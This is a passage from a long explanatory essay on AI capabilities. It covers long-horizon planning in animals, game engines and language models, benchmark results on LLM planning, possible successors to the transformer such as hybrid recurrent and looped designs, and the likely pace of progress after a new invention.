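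Safety testing may slow the process more than any of these. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that it loses its certification, not that it takes computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and customers' own checks all apply to one particular set of weights. If a company pooled the lessons from all copies of its model every night, it would have a new, untested model every morning. It would have to test its models much faster, let the lessons accumulate between releases, or accept the risk of skipping the tests.

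## Planning over long horizons

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. A clerk who remembered every lesson from her job would still need to plan what to do next. A commuter is planning when he hears that his train line is closed, compares the bus with the bicycle and picks the faster, but not when he takes the usual train out of habit. Computers can easily look one or two steps ahead, but the number of possible futures grows so fast with each step that looking far ahead requires a different approach.

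### Why long plans need subgoals

A task with 12 steps and 10 options at each step has 10^12, or a trillion, possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need almost 12 days to check them all.

Now divide the task into three stages of four steps, with 10 candidate subgoals for each stage. The planner first compares the 10^3 possible chains of subgoals and picks one. It then looks for four steps that complete each stage, which means checking 10^4 sequences per stage. The total is

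10^3 + 3 × 10^4 = 31,000

and the same computer finishes in about three hundredths of a second.

This works only if the planner can solve the stages separately. It can't if, for example, a shortcut in the first stage burns fuel needed in the third. Some subgoals may also turn out to be unreachable. To be safe, the planner could check the routes from each subgoal to every subgoal in the next stage. That takes 210,000 evaluations, still almost five million times fewer than a trillion.

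The calculation takes the candidate subgoals as given, but inventing them is the hard part. Russell estimates that doing a PhD takes about a trillion actions, if each command to a muscle counts as one. Nobody plans these individually, because language and culture provide larger actions, such as buying a plane ticket. That action did not exist in 1910, when anyone who wanted to fly had to write letters and negotiate with aviation pioneers. People also plan the near future in more detail than the distant future. Someone typing plans the next few words down to the finger movements, but plans next month's house move only vaguely.

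By 2019, algorithms could build complex plans from such a library if programmers supplied it. Russell thought the main missing piece was a way for machines to create the library themselves, which he called discovering actions. Engineers can train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but the idea of standing up came from the engineers. He wanted a robot that starts out knowing only that it can send currents to its motors, and discovers that standing up is useful for walking, running and seeing over walls. He thought this advance could come at any moment, by combining existing ideas in the right way.

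### How far ahead animals and people look

Planning is hard to demonstrate in animals, because an animal may choose an object it has learned to value without predicting how it will use it. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let bonobos and orangutans choose among tools, only some of which could get food out of an apparatus. The apes then had to leave the room and bring the tool back an hour later or, in some tests, the next morning. They saved suitable tools more often than unsuitable ones. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar behaviour in five ravens, which chose a tool for opening a box, or a token they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they could use it.

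Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already earned food with the same objects, so the birds may simply have come to prefer them. Johan Lind, one of the researchers behind the sequence hypothesis, tested this kind of explanation in 2018 by simulating both the ape and the raven experiments. His simulated animals learned the value of objects and actions from experience and never predicted anything, yet they behaved much as the real ones had. The original experiments therefore can't show that apes or ravens plan, although they don't rule it out.

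Redshaw and Suddendorf had tried a simpler test in 2016. They dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it could fall out of either exit. From the first trial, most four-year-olds held a hand under each exit. Two-year-olds and great apes usually covered only one, as if they were considering only one outcome. But the apes may not have understood the tube. In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees two pieces of food to protect from a human competitor. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when they couldn't tell which one the competitor would try to take, so they may be able to prepare for two outcomes when they understand the situation.

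Adult humans don't look especially far ahead by brute force either. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied people playing a version of four-in-a-row on a 36-square board. They fitted a model to each player's choices. The model searches a tree of possible moves, drops unpromising branches and sometimes misses a feature of the board. As players gained experience, they searched deeper and judged positions better, overlooking fewer features.

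Good subgoals can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a Go player has to examine. Russell estimates that Lee Sedol probably examined at most a few thousand possibilities per move in his 2016 match against AlphaGo, which examined millions or more. Human players think in terms of aims, such as keeping a group of stones alive, so they can dismiss whole classes of moves that don't address a threat.

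### Searching with a learned evaluation

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learned chess and shogi. Like its predecessor, it searches ahead from each position, guided by a network that judges positions and suggests moves. To decide which move to explore next, AlphaZero gives each one a score of roughly

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of trying that move so far, P is the network's initial rating of the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

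Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average result of 0.50 and an initial probability of 0.6, so that move scores 0.57. It has tried another move only 10 times, with an average result of 0.45 and an initial probability of 0.3, so that move scores 0.72. The search explores the second move next because it has tried it far fewer times. In chess, AlphaZero beat the conventional program Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

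AlphaZero can compute the exact result of each move because programmers gave it the rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict the consequences instead. It predicts only what its search uses: the likely reward, the value of the position and the promising moves, rather than the full future board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go and also learned 57 Atari video games, though it trained separately for each game.

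### World models

MuZero's predictor is a world model, a learned model of what will follow from an action. Outside games, the world contains too much detail to predict. A model that tried to forecast a street scene pixel by pixel would use most of its computation on leaves and reflections. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed predicting an abstract description of the scene that leaves out whatever is unpredictable or irrelevant. He also wanted several levels of description, so that a machine could plan a journey by taxi and plane before working out how to move its legs. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how a machine could learn these levels.

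Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) carried out part of the proposal. It learned from over a million hours of video, and Meta then used about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a version that also accounts for a robot's actions. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, considers many possible movements, and chooses those whose predicted result is most like the goal. After each movement, it takes in a new image and replans. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had never trained. For those tasks, however, the researchers also gave it pictures of intermediate goals, such as the hand holding the object, so people had done the part Russell considered hardest.

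Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns by practicing in a world model. It simulates short series of events, typically about 15 steps long, to learn which actions lead to reward, and it uses a learned estimate of the reward that would come after those steps. Keeping the simulations short limits prediction errors, which build up because each prediction is based on the last. The third version was the first system to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without copying human players. Collecting a diamond takes thousands of actions, but people had again supplied subgoals by having the game environment reward each of 12 milestones on the way, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

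### Learning larger actions

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh precisely defined larger actions, which they called options. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing steps while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "open the door" can start in front of a closed door, guides the hand to the handle, and stops when the door is open. A planner that knows where each option usually ends can treat it as one step.

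Learning useful options has proved much harder than defining them. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues introduced the option-critic method, which learns how an option chooses its steps and when it stops, adjusting both to increase reward. It assumes that every option can start anywhere instead of learning where each should start. Without extra incentives, its options tend to shrink to single steps, or one option grows until it does the whole task. Either outcome can earn as much reward as a sensible division of the task, so optimizing for reward alone does little to favor reusable options. More recently, Sutton has proposed that an agent turn features it has learned into subgoals, learn an option for reaching each one, and plan with the results. This could produce the library Russell asked for, but it depends on continual learning algorithms that Sutton is still developing.

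### Plans written in words

A reasoning model plans by writing out possible steps, working out what they would lead to, and backing up if it finds a problem. It does not need to discover that "book a venue" is a useful action, because people have written about booking venues many times. Training on text teaches the model many of the useful actions that human culture has accumulated. This may be why language models overtook decades of research on learned options in everyday planning, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

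A good intermediate stage can greatly reduce the search needed to find a plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found an example in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini models. When the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the model often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. That plan is usually longer than necessary, but it replaces an enormous search with two simple stages.

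### Whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has been the best-known critic of claims that language models can plan. His group's test, *PlanBench* (2022), relies mainly on Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement into another. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM could not solve any problem with five blocks. In a preliminary test, people solved 78 percent of the planning problems.

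Later models did better, so the group checked whether they were planning or recalling familiar examples. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic of Blocksworld but changes the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack". This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the logic, but most language models failed almost completely. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves and should suggest plans to an outside program that checks them and sends back the errors.

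OpenAI's o1 weakened the case in September 2024, though the group's first paper about it was still titled *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) ("LRMs" are large reasoning models). According to the follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), an early version of o1 solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 percent of the Mystery ones. When random strings replaced the misleading words, it solved 37.3 percent, where earlier models had solved none. These problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

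Corrêa and colleagues then created 45 new, much harder problems in each of eight areas, including deliveries, lifts and the puzzle game Sokoban. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
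|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the main international planning competition in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the problems used ordinary names, and almost as many when the names were replaced. Gemini may have benefited from memory, since its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight areas from their structure, even with every name replaced. But recognition explains little of its success, because replacing the names led it to solve seven fewer problems in the areas it recognised and seven fewer in those it didn't.

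GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 steps. A model that can't correct its mistakes must make fewer than about 1 in 2,500 steps wrong to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. But the plan was for operating lifts, which involves repeating the same few actions, so its length shows high reliability more than deep search. Conventional planners still did much better on lift problems overall and on planning routes for planetary rovers, where the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

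The claims that language models can't plan at all, or that they succeed only by matching familiar words, are therefore out of date. But in these tests the language models needed large clusters of chips, while the conventional planners often needed only seconds on one processor core. The tests also accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest one.

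Formal planning tools now help some language models less than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that adds such tools to a language model. On PlanBench, the system raised the score of GPT-5-mini, a small model, from 77 to 92 percent. It also greatly improved GPT-5.4, which then solved every problem in three of four areas. Gemini-3-flash scored about 97 percent with or without the system.

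### Two planning abilities

Good average scores could hide a particular weakness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models, with up to 27 billion weights, on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Some were about whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Others were about whether a situation can ever be reached, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Planning researchers call such facts landmarks. For example, a parcel that has to cross the sea must at some point be on a ship or a plane.

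The researchers compared statistical models of the answers. In the model that explained the answers best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of success on two separate abilities. Being good at one therefore can't make up for being bad at the other.

Larger size and longer written reasoning improved the models' judgment of single actions, but barely improved their ability to judge what is reachable or to find landmarks. Letting the models keep files of visited situations and dead ends didn't help most of them. In some cases, a network contained useful information but didn't use it. A simple program that read a network's internal activity could distinguish valid answers from invalid ones 66 percent of the time, while the network's own verdicts were right only half the time.

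A landmark is a natural subgoal, so the models were weakest at the step that makes long plans practical. The strongest models may not share this weakness, since the models that Huang and colleagues tested are far smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. If the strongest models do share it, it would be a good candidate for a missing invention, because more computing power alone would not fix it.

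Mathematics also provides evidence that AI can work with new subgoals. Nobody could find a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a single sequence of steps. The search has to go through intermediate results, which serve as subgoals, and many of those for a new proof would not exist in any library. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the result alone doesn't show which of them thought of the important subgoals.

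### A week of work

Software projects resemble ordinary work more than block puzzles do, because the plan has to change as problems appear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's time horizon at both the usual 50 percent reliability and at 80 percent. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and its successor, released two and a half months later, at about 12.

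Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By November, Faisal (2026) had reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. It takes about four doublings to get from GPT-5's time horizon to 40 hours.

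The exact lengths are uncertain. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a wide 95 percent interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contained few long tasks and METR had only guessed how long people would need for some of them. METR has also changed its tests. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a revised set of tasks, mostly with similar results (METR, 2026), and the November update added far longer tasks. The flat stretch in difficulty that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the recent gains, since difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes.

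An agent can also complete a long task without making a long plan. When writing software, it can try something, run the tests and fix what failed, so it may finish a week's work while rarely thinking more than a few steps ahead. People work in much the same way. This approach fails when feedback comes late or mistakes are permanent. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as one example of work where success is slow to confirm. A poor choice might waste a year before anyone notices, and trial and error can't replace good prediction there.

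### Language and planning: one ability or two?

AI systems have acquired language and planning separately. AlphaZero plans but has no language, and GPT-3.5 wrote fluently but solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. If human language and planning grew from one mental change, as the sequence hypothesis proposes, a machine that fully mastered one might be expected to have the other. Russell made a similar point in 2022 about search engines, which remember very well but cannot plan, and chess programs, which do the opposite. Some adults who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can also still play chess and solve logic problems, though they had language when they learned to do so.

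Some people who write about AI risk still see a deeper connection. They think general intelligence is a planning method that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has created it. A person who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, could probably work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game. An animal, by contrast, is thought to learn a concept together with its use, as when it tastes a new fruit and learns at once what the fruit is and whether it is good. On this view, inventing concepts and being able to plan with them would each be of little use without the other, so the two would have to develop together, and a machine would have either both or neither.

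Critics argue that humans need no special planner, because language and culture alone might explain the gap between human and animal planning by giving humans better concepts to plan with. Animals already form abstractions and learn flexibly from experience, but they can't be told the rules of a game. The critics add that programmers have combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms for decades without a sudden leap, and that most improvement came from accumulating particular concepts and tricks. Those who believe humans do have a special planner reply that if apes had the necessary planning ability, more species should have developed something like early human culture. One answer is that humans were unusual in having hands well suited to making and using tools.

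The obfuscated tests closely resemble the tic-tac-toe example, since a model receives rules for objects and actions with meaningless names and has to plan without practice. The results fit an ability that grows over several generations better than one that a system either has or lacks, even though GPT-4.1 solved none of these problems and GPT-5 solved 152. The earlier o1 had already solved about half of the much simpler Mystery problems, and the models after GPT-5 kept improving. The change also came mainly from training models to reason, without replacing the transformer.

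But in those tests the rules supply every object and action, so a model can succeed without inventing any. A stricter test would put a system in an unfamiliar world with only basic movements and no names, milestones or human descriptions. Researchers would check whether it invents larger actions and reuses them for new goals. In Russell's example, standing up would count only if the robot later used it for a new goal, such as seeing over a wall.

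## How a successor to the transformer would be found and recognised

Training in reasoning gave transformers planning abilities that critics thought they lacked, so a new architecture now has to outperform a much stronger transformer than it would have in 2022. Researchers constantly propose new designs, and most do well in their inventors' own tests. To find out whether one is a real successor, someone has to write fast software for it, find the settings that suit it, and train it at several sizes alongside a transformer optimised just as carefully.

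### Chips, software and settings

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. The transformer suits them very well because it mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, which graphics chips do extremely fast. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this advantage reinforces itself. A design that is cheap to train on existing chips attracts more tests, better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable. Chips built specifically for transformers could widen the gap. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such chips might shut out text diffusion, in which a model learns by restoring missing words, even if text diffusion would be better in the long run.

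Software alone can make a new design run at half the speed it could reach. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that rewriting the code for one new layer made it two to three times as fast when making predictions, and about twice as fast when working out corrections to the weights. The software that serves models to users may need changes too. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, and a transformer can reuse its stored numbers for that text up to the exact word where two requests diverge. A layer that blends everything into one memory can do this only if the software saved a copy of the memory at the right point. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had to write new caching software before others could run its Kimi K3 model efficiently.

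New designs also need new training settings. The Qwen team found that its architecture and training algorithm together worked best with a higher learning rate and more text per update than its earlier models had used. Anyone who had tested the design with the old settings would have underestimated it.

Small tests can hide a new design's strengths or its flaws. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, so a test with very little compute could have missed it. When the Qwen team removed the signals that tell attention layers where each word stands, pretraining hardly changed, but after later training the model was much more likely to keep writing without end. Yet according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 has no such signals in any layer. The same change can evidently hurt one design and suit another, so it is risky to judge a new part by testing it inside an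 old model.

### Recurrent layers and a fair test

The contender that has come furthest brings back the fixed-size memory of the LSTM in a form that chips can train quickly. Its relatives include state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. One widely used version, Gated DeltaNet, stores associations and updates them by a rule that, for a single number, comes to

new memory = a · old memory + b · (new value − a · old memory)

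where a sets how much of the old memory survives and b sets how strongly the layer writes. Suppose a story has said that a box holds 2 coins and now says that it holds 5. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the memory moves from 2 to 3.4. If b is 1, it moves to exactly 5. A simpler memory that only added new information to old would hold 7.

For 32,000 tokens of text, such a layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory, while a full attention layer of similar size needs 512. But a small memory can't hold every detail. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Olmo Hybrid*, using short computer programs. When a model had to look up one entry in a list of 128 bits, the transformer was almost always right, while a purely recurrent network was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the model had to follow a long series of changes to a program's variables, the transformer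 did badly and the recurrent network was nearly perfect. A hybrid, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, did well at both tasks, and also at a combined task on which the other two failed.

A transformer can get round its weakness by writing out intermediate steps, so these results don't prove that a hybrid can do useful work that a reasoning model can't. Merrill and colleagues, who mostly work at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore also ran a careful comparison on ordinary text. They trained all three designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, with the same data and optimiser settings. They measured each model after five different amounts of text, which gave 35 results per design, and fitted

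L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A smaller B saves a fixed multiple of the text, while a larger β gives a growing advantage and would be a much stronger sign of a breakthrough.

The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need

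(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as much text. The team's own projections, which use all the fitted numbers, put the saving at 1.3 times for a model with 1 billion weights and 1.9 times for one with 70 billion. The purely recurrent network shows why several sizes matter. It needed more text than the transformer at 1 billion weights, but the curves predict that it would need about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. A team that had tested only the smaller size would have dropped it.

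These projections are uncertain. At 10^22 operations, the 95 percent interval for the difference in error between the hybrid and the transformer includes zero. But the team also trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights on up to 6 trillion tokens, and its error came within 0.3 percent of the prediction. It matched the institute's earlier transformer on a broad knowledge test after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. After a further stage of training it was ahead in every main category, though slightly behind on two of the four tests that the institute had kept out of the earlier model's development.

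The Qwen team got a similar result with a larger mixture-of-experts model that had 25 billion weights and used 3 billion for each token. After training on 480 billion tokens, the hybrid beat a version with full attention on eight of nine benchmarks, averaging 53.8 percent against 49.9. The exception was a coding test. Another controlled study, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), compared transformers, Mamba and hybrids with up to 3 billion weights at five compute budgets.

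Hybrids have since reached the largest open models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and 69 of its 93 layers use a refined form of Gated DeltaNet. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November, kept all 69. In its announcement of K3, Kimi estimated a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over the previous model, but that figure combines the effects of all the changes, including better data and training.

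Some leading models already use ordinary attention in only about a quarter of their layers. Replacing it in the other layers brought no obvious leap in ability, which is consistent with a saving of less than twofold. By comparison, the move from the LSTM to the transformer brought an estimated 77-fold saving at 2017 levels of compute.

### Reasoning without writing words

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred. If a problem needs more steps than that, a reasoning model has to write its intermediate results as text, one token at a time. Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, regards this as a patch for an architecture that lacks depth. His argument appears in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article about Core Automation, the start-up he co-founded.

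Looped models get more depth by sending each token through the same layers several times before producing a word. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, the models matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion weights on most benchmarks. They also learned to stop early on easy words. In smaller experiments, looped and ordinary networks both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, but the looped networks were better at combining facts they already had.

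Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, however, so matching a model with 8 billion saves memory rather than computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off with 116 training runs. They kept the depth of the calculation the same and used one, two, four or eight passes. Their fitted formula for a looped model's effective size is

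weights used once + r^0.46 · weights in the loop

where r is the number of passes. Four passes make the looped part worth about 1.9 times its size, but they cost four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million weights therefore predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, and cost as much to train as one with a billion. The disadvantage was still there in a test with about 20 times the compute of the main experiments.

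Researchers can use the exponent as a simple measure of progress. At 1, looping would be as good as adding new layers, and above 1 it would be better. One known change to how information passes between loops raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65. Text prediction may also be the wrong test for a design meant for reasoning, because earlier comparisons at equal compute found that looped models matched or outperformed ordinary ones on reasoning benchmarks.

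Developers may not need to train a new model from scratch to use loops. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) added them to existing models with up to 30 billion weights. At twice the original compute, scores rose on every benchmark, and a model with 4 billion weights scored slightly higher than a conventionally trained one with 8 billion. The gains levelled off after five loops.

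### Pathway's design

The company Pathway has moved further from the transformer. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose short-term memory consists of connections between artificial neurons. A connection gets stronger when activity in one neuron is followed by activity in the other, and only a small share of the neurons are active at a time. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, the design performed about as well as a transformer built like GPT-2 with the same number of weights and the same training data. This shows that the design works with language, but because GPT-2 dates from 2019, it doesn't show that the design can compete with a modern transformer.

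*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes Pathway's newer model, which combines this kind of memory with repeated internal calculation. The model has 150 million weights and solves visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. With two attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 118 of 400 public puzzles, or 29.5 percent, at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. A small OpenAI model scored 34.2 percent and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut.

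Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the scientists' view that this is the start of a "post-transformer" era. The comparison with OpenAI's model can't show that, because Pathway trained its model on puzzles of this type, while OpenAI's also writes prose and code, and Pathway included only hardware rental in its costs. Much of the design is secret, and the auditors who reproduced the score were co-authors of the paper and had no access to the weights.

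The paper's most informative tests made one puzzle harder by adding bars. The model saw examples with two to four coloured bars, then had to arrange a larger number by length. It was almost always right with five bars, but only 29 times out of 36 with six and once out of 24 with eight. In a separate run on 24 puzzles with eight bars, it solved none when all the examples had fewer bars, but 13 when one of the examples had eight. A person who had understood "sort from shortest to tallest" would find eight bars hardly any harder than five.

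Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, said in an interview, *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), that transformers are naturally ill-suited to handling time and learning from experience. She may be right, but testing her alternative would require building it as a general language model at several sizes and comparing it with an up-to-date transformer.

### Would someone have found it already?

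AI companies employ thousands of capable researchers, and a method that did the same work with a hundredth of the compute would be worth a fortune. One objection is that if such a method existed and people could find it, somebody would have found it by now.

Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook simple, valuable ideas for years. Besides wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, *Foom & Doom 1* mentions the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. None of these had anything like AI's budget. The Riemann hypothesis is a better example, because its prize has long gone unclaimed even though some of the world's best mathematicians have tried to win it. Byrnes imagines a critic replying that billions of dollars of effort would have solved it, and answers that it might have, but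 not necessarily.

The proof of November 2026 supports both sides. Generations of experts had failed to find a proof that was possible all along, so failure to find something valuable is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But the proof came soon after wealthy companies began applying powerful AI systems to mathematics, as the critic would have predicted.

The strength of the objection depends on what AI's money has been spent on. Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company whose co-founder Llion Jones is one of the transformer's inventors, points out that many researchers have an incentive to fix problems within the current approach, because adjusting it keeps working. A new approach may look worse at first. Byrnes expects this to be especially true of a brain-like method, which would have to build up to human knowledge without the quick start that language models get from copying text. For most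 of its development, it would have trouble attracting attention or money. The billions spent on refining transformers are therefore weaker evidence about such a method than about, for example, another way to arrange attention layers.

### AI as the inventor

AI systems could search where people have little incentive to look. Byrnes doubted in 2025 that language models would be more than useful tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that as a general prediction, but a proof checker can definitively establish whether a proof is correct, whereas it may take an expensive training run to show that a promising architecture works.

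The first large attempt was ASI-Arch, a system described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It proposed designs, wrote the code, trained the models and used the results to decide what to try next. In 1,773 experiments, it produced 105 designs that the team considered better than the best human ones. The best of these improved on DeltaNet, the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet, by nearly three times as much as the human-designed Mamba2 did.

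All the designs were forms of linear attention, the family that includes DeltaNet, because the team told the system to search there. A later system, described in *ASI-Evolve* (2026), also took DeltaNet as its reference and raised average accuracy from 55.76 to 57.28 percent. On tests not used in the search, the gain was smaller, from 44.74 to 45.40 percent. Its best designs shared the sensible idea of adjusting the amount of computation to the input. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses teams of agents to search the same family.

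These systems have refined and recombined existing ideas, but none has found an architecture that was new in the way the transformer was. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) found the same tendency in AI agents that designed parts of computer chips. Only one of the designs examined for novelty went beyond known methods.

An automated search also has to judge which ideas are worth an expensive test, and AI is not yet good at judging research proposals. TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published with Anthropic in August 2026, tests how well a judge can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If AI judges architectures no better than that, it might not recognise which strange ideas deserve a test, but it could try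 many more of them if experiments become cheap enough.

AI is also reducing the advantage that existing software gives the transformer. Late in the development of Kimi K3, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up low-level code. If that becomes routine, a small team will be able to test an unusual design fairly without a large group of specialist programmers.

### How many inventions are missing?

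In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them were academics, and they answered before the largest gains from reasoning models.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is one of the few people to have estimated how many more breakthroughs are needed for AGI. In late 2025 he suspected one or two, though he thought scaling might be enough. "It's Soon", in The Free Press Journal, reported that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. If he still thinks an invention is missing, he must expect someone to make it within that time.

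Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He thought the main gap was that models generalise much worse than people. Yann LeCun left Meta around the same time to build systems based on world models, because he does not believe larger language models will reach human-level intelligence.

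Jones's company, Sakana AI, wrote in September 2026 that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. It lists three things that living brains do and current AI does not: learning continuously, generalising from little data and exploring out of curiosity. It does not say whether one invention would supply all three.

Jerry Tworek, Anil's co-founder, has changed his mind the most. At OpenAI he believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. He now says that models cannot keep learning after release, 机器之心 reported in August 2026. He wants to build that ability into the architecture, possibly without giving up the transformer entirely. He also suspects that the brain uses several learning methods, since practising a football kick and understanding a proof seem to work differently, and if so,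 no single algorithm would be enough.

Sutskever, LeCun, Jones and Tworek all co-founded companies that are betting on new research, so they have a commercial reason to say that something is missing, just as companies selling transformers have a reason to say that little is missing. The four founders also made these statements before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tworek's failed forecast for 2025 shows that even someone who helped build the leading systems can misjudge what those systems still lack.

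## How quickly capability would change after the invention

An invention makes AI more useful only after somebody has built a large version, trained it, corrected its worst faults and given people access to it. For the transformer, these steps took about five and a half years. Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI could go from looking irrelevant to outperforming people at almost everything within two years, and perhaps within a single training run. Whether he is right depends largely on which of the steps that slowed the transformer would also slow the new kind of AI.

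### From the transformer to ChatGPT

| Date | Step | Months since the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, a translation system | 0 |
| June 2018 | OpenAI trains GPT-1, with 117 million weights | 12 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights | 20 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, with 175 billion weights | 35 |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions | 55 |
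| November 2022 | ChatGPT | 65 |

The first demonstration of the transformer needed only a small experiment. Google's team trained its best translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. If an architecture's advantage appears only at large scale, demonstrating it takes longer, because someone has to pay for a big experiment before there is good evidence that it will work.

Scaling up was slower. GPT-3 took roughly 14,000 times as much compute as that translation model. OpenAI needed money, chips and software that could spread one model across thousands of chips. It also needed a reason to spend so much, and Kaplan's team published its scaling laws only four months before GPT-3.

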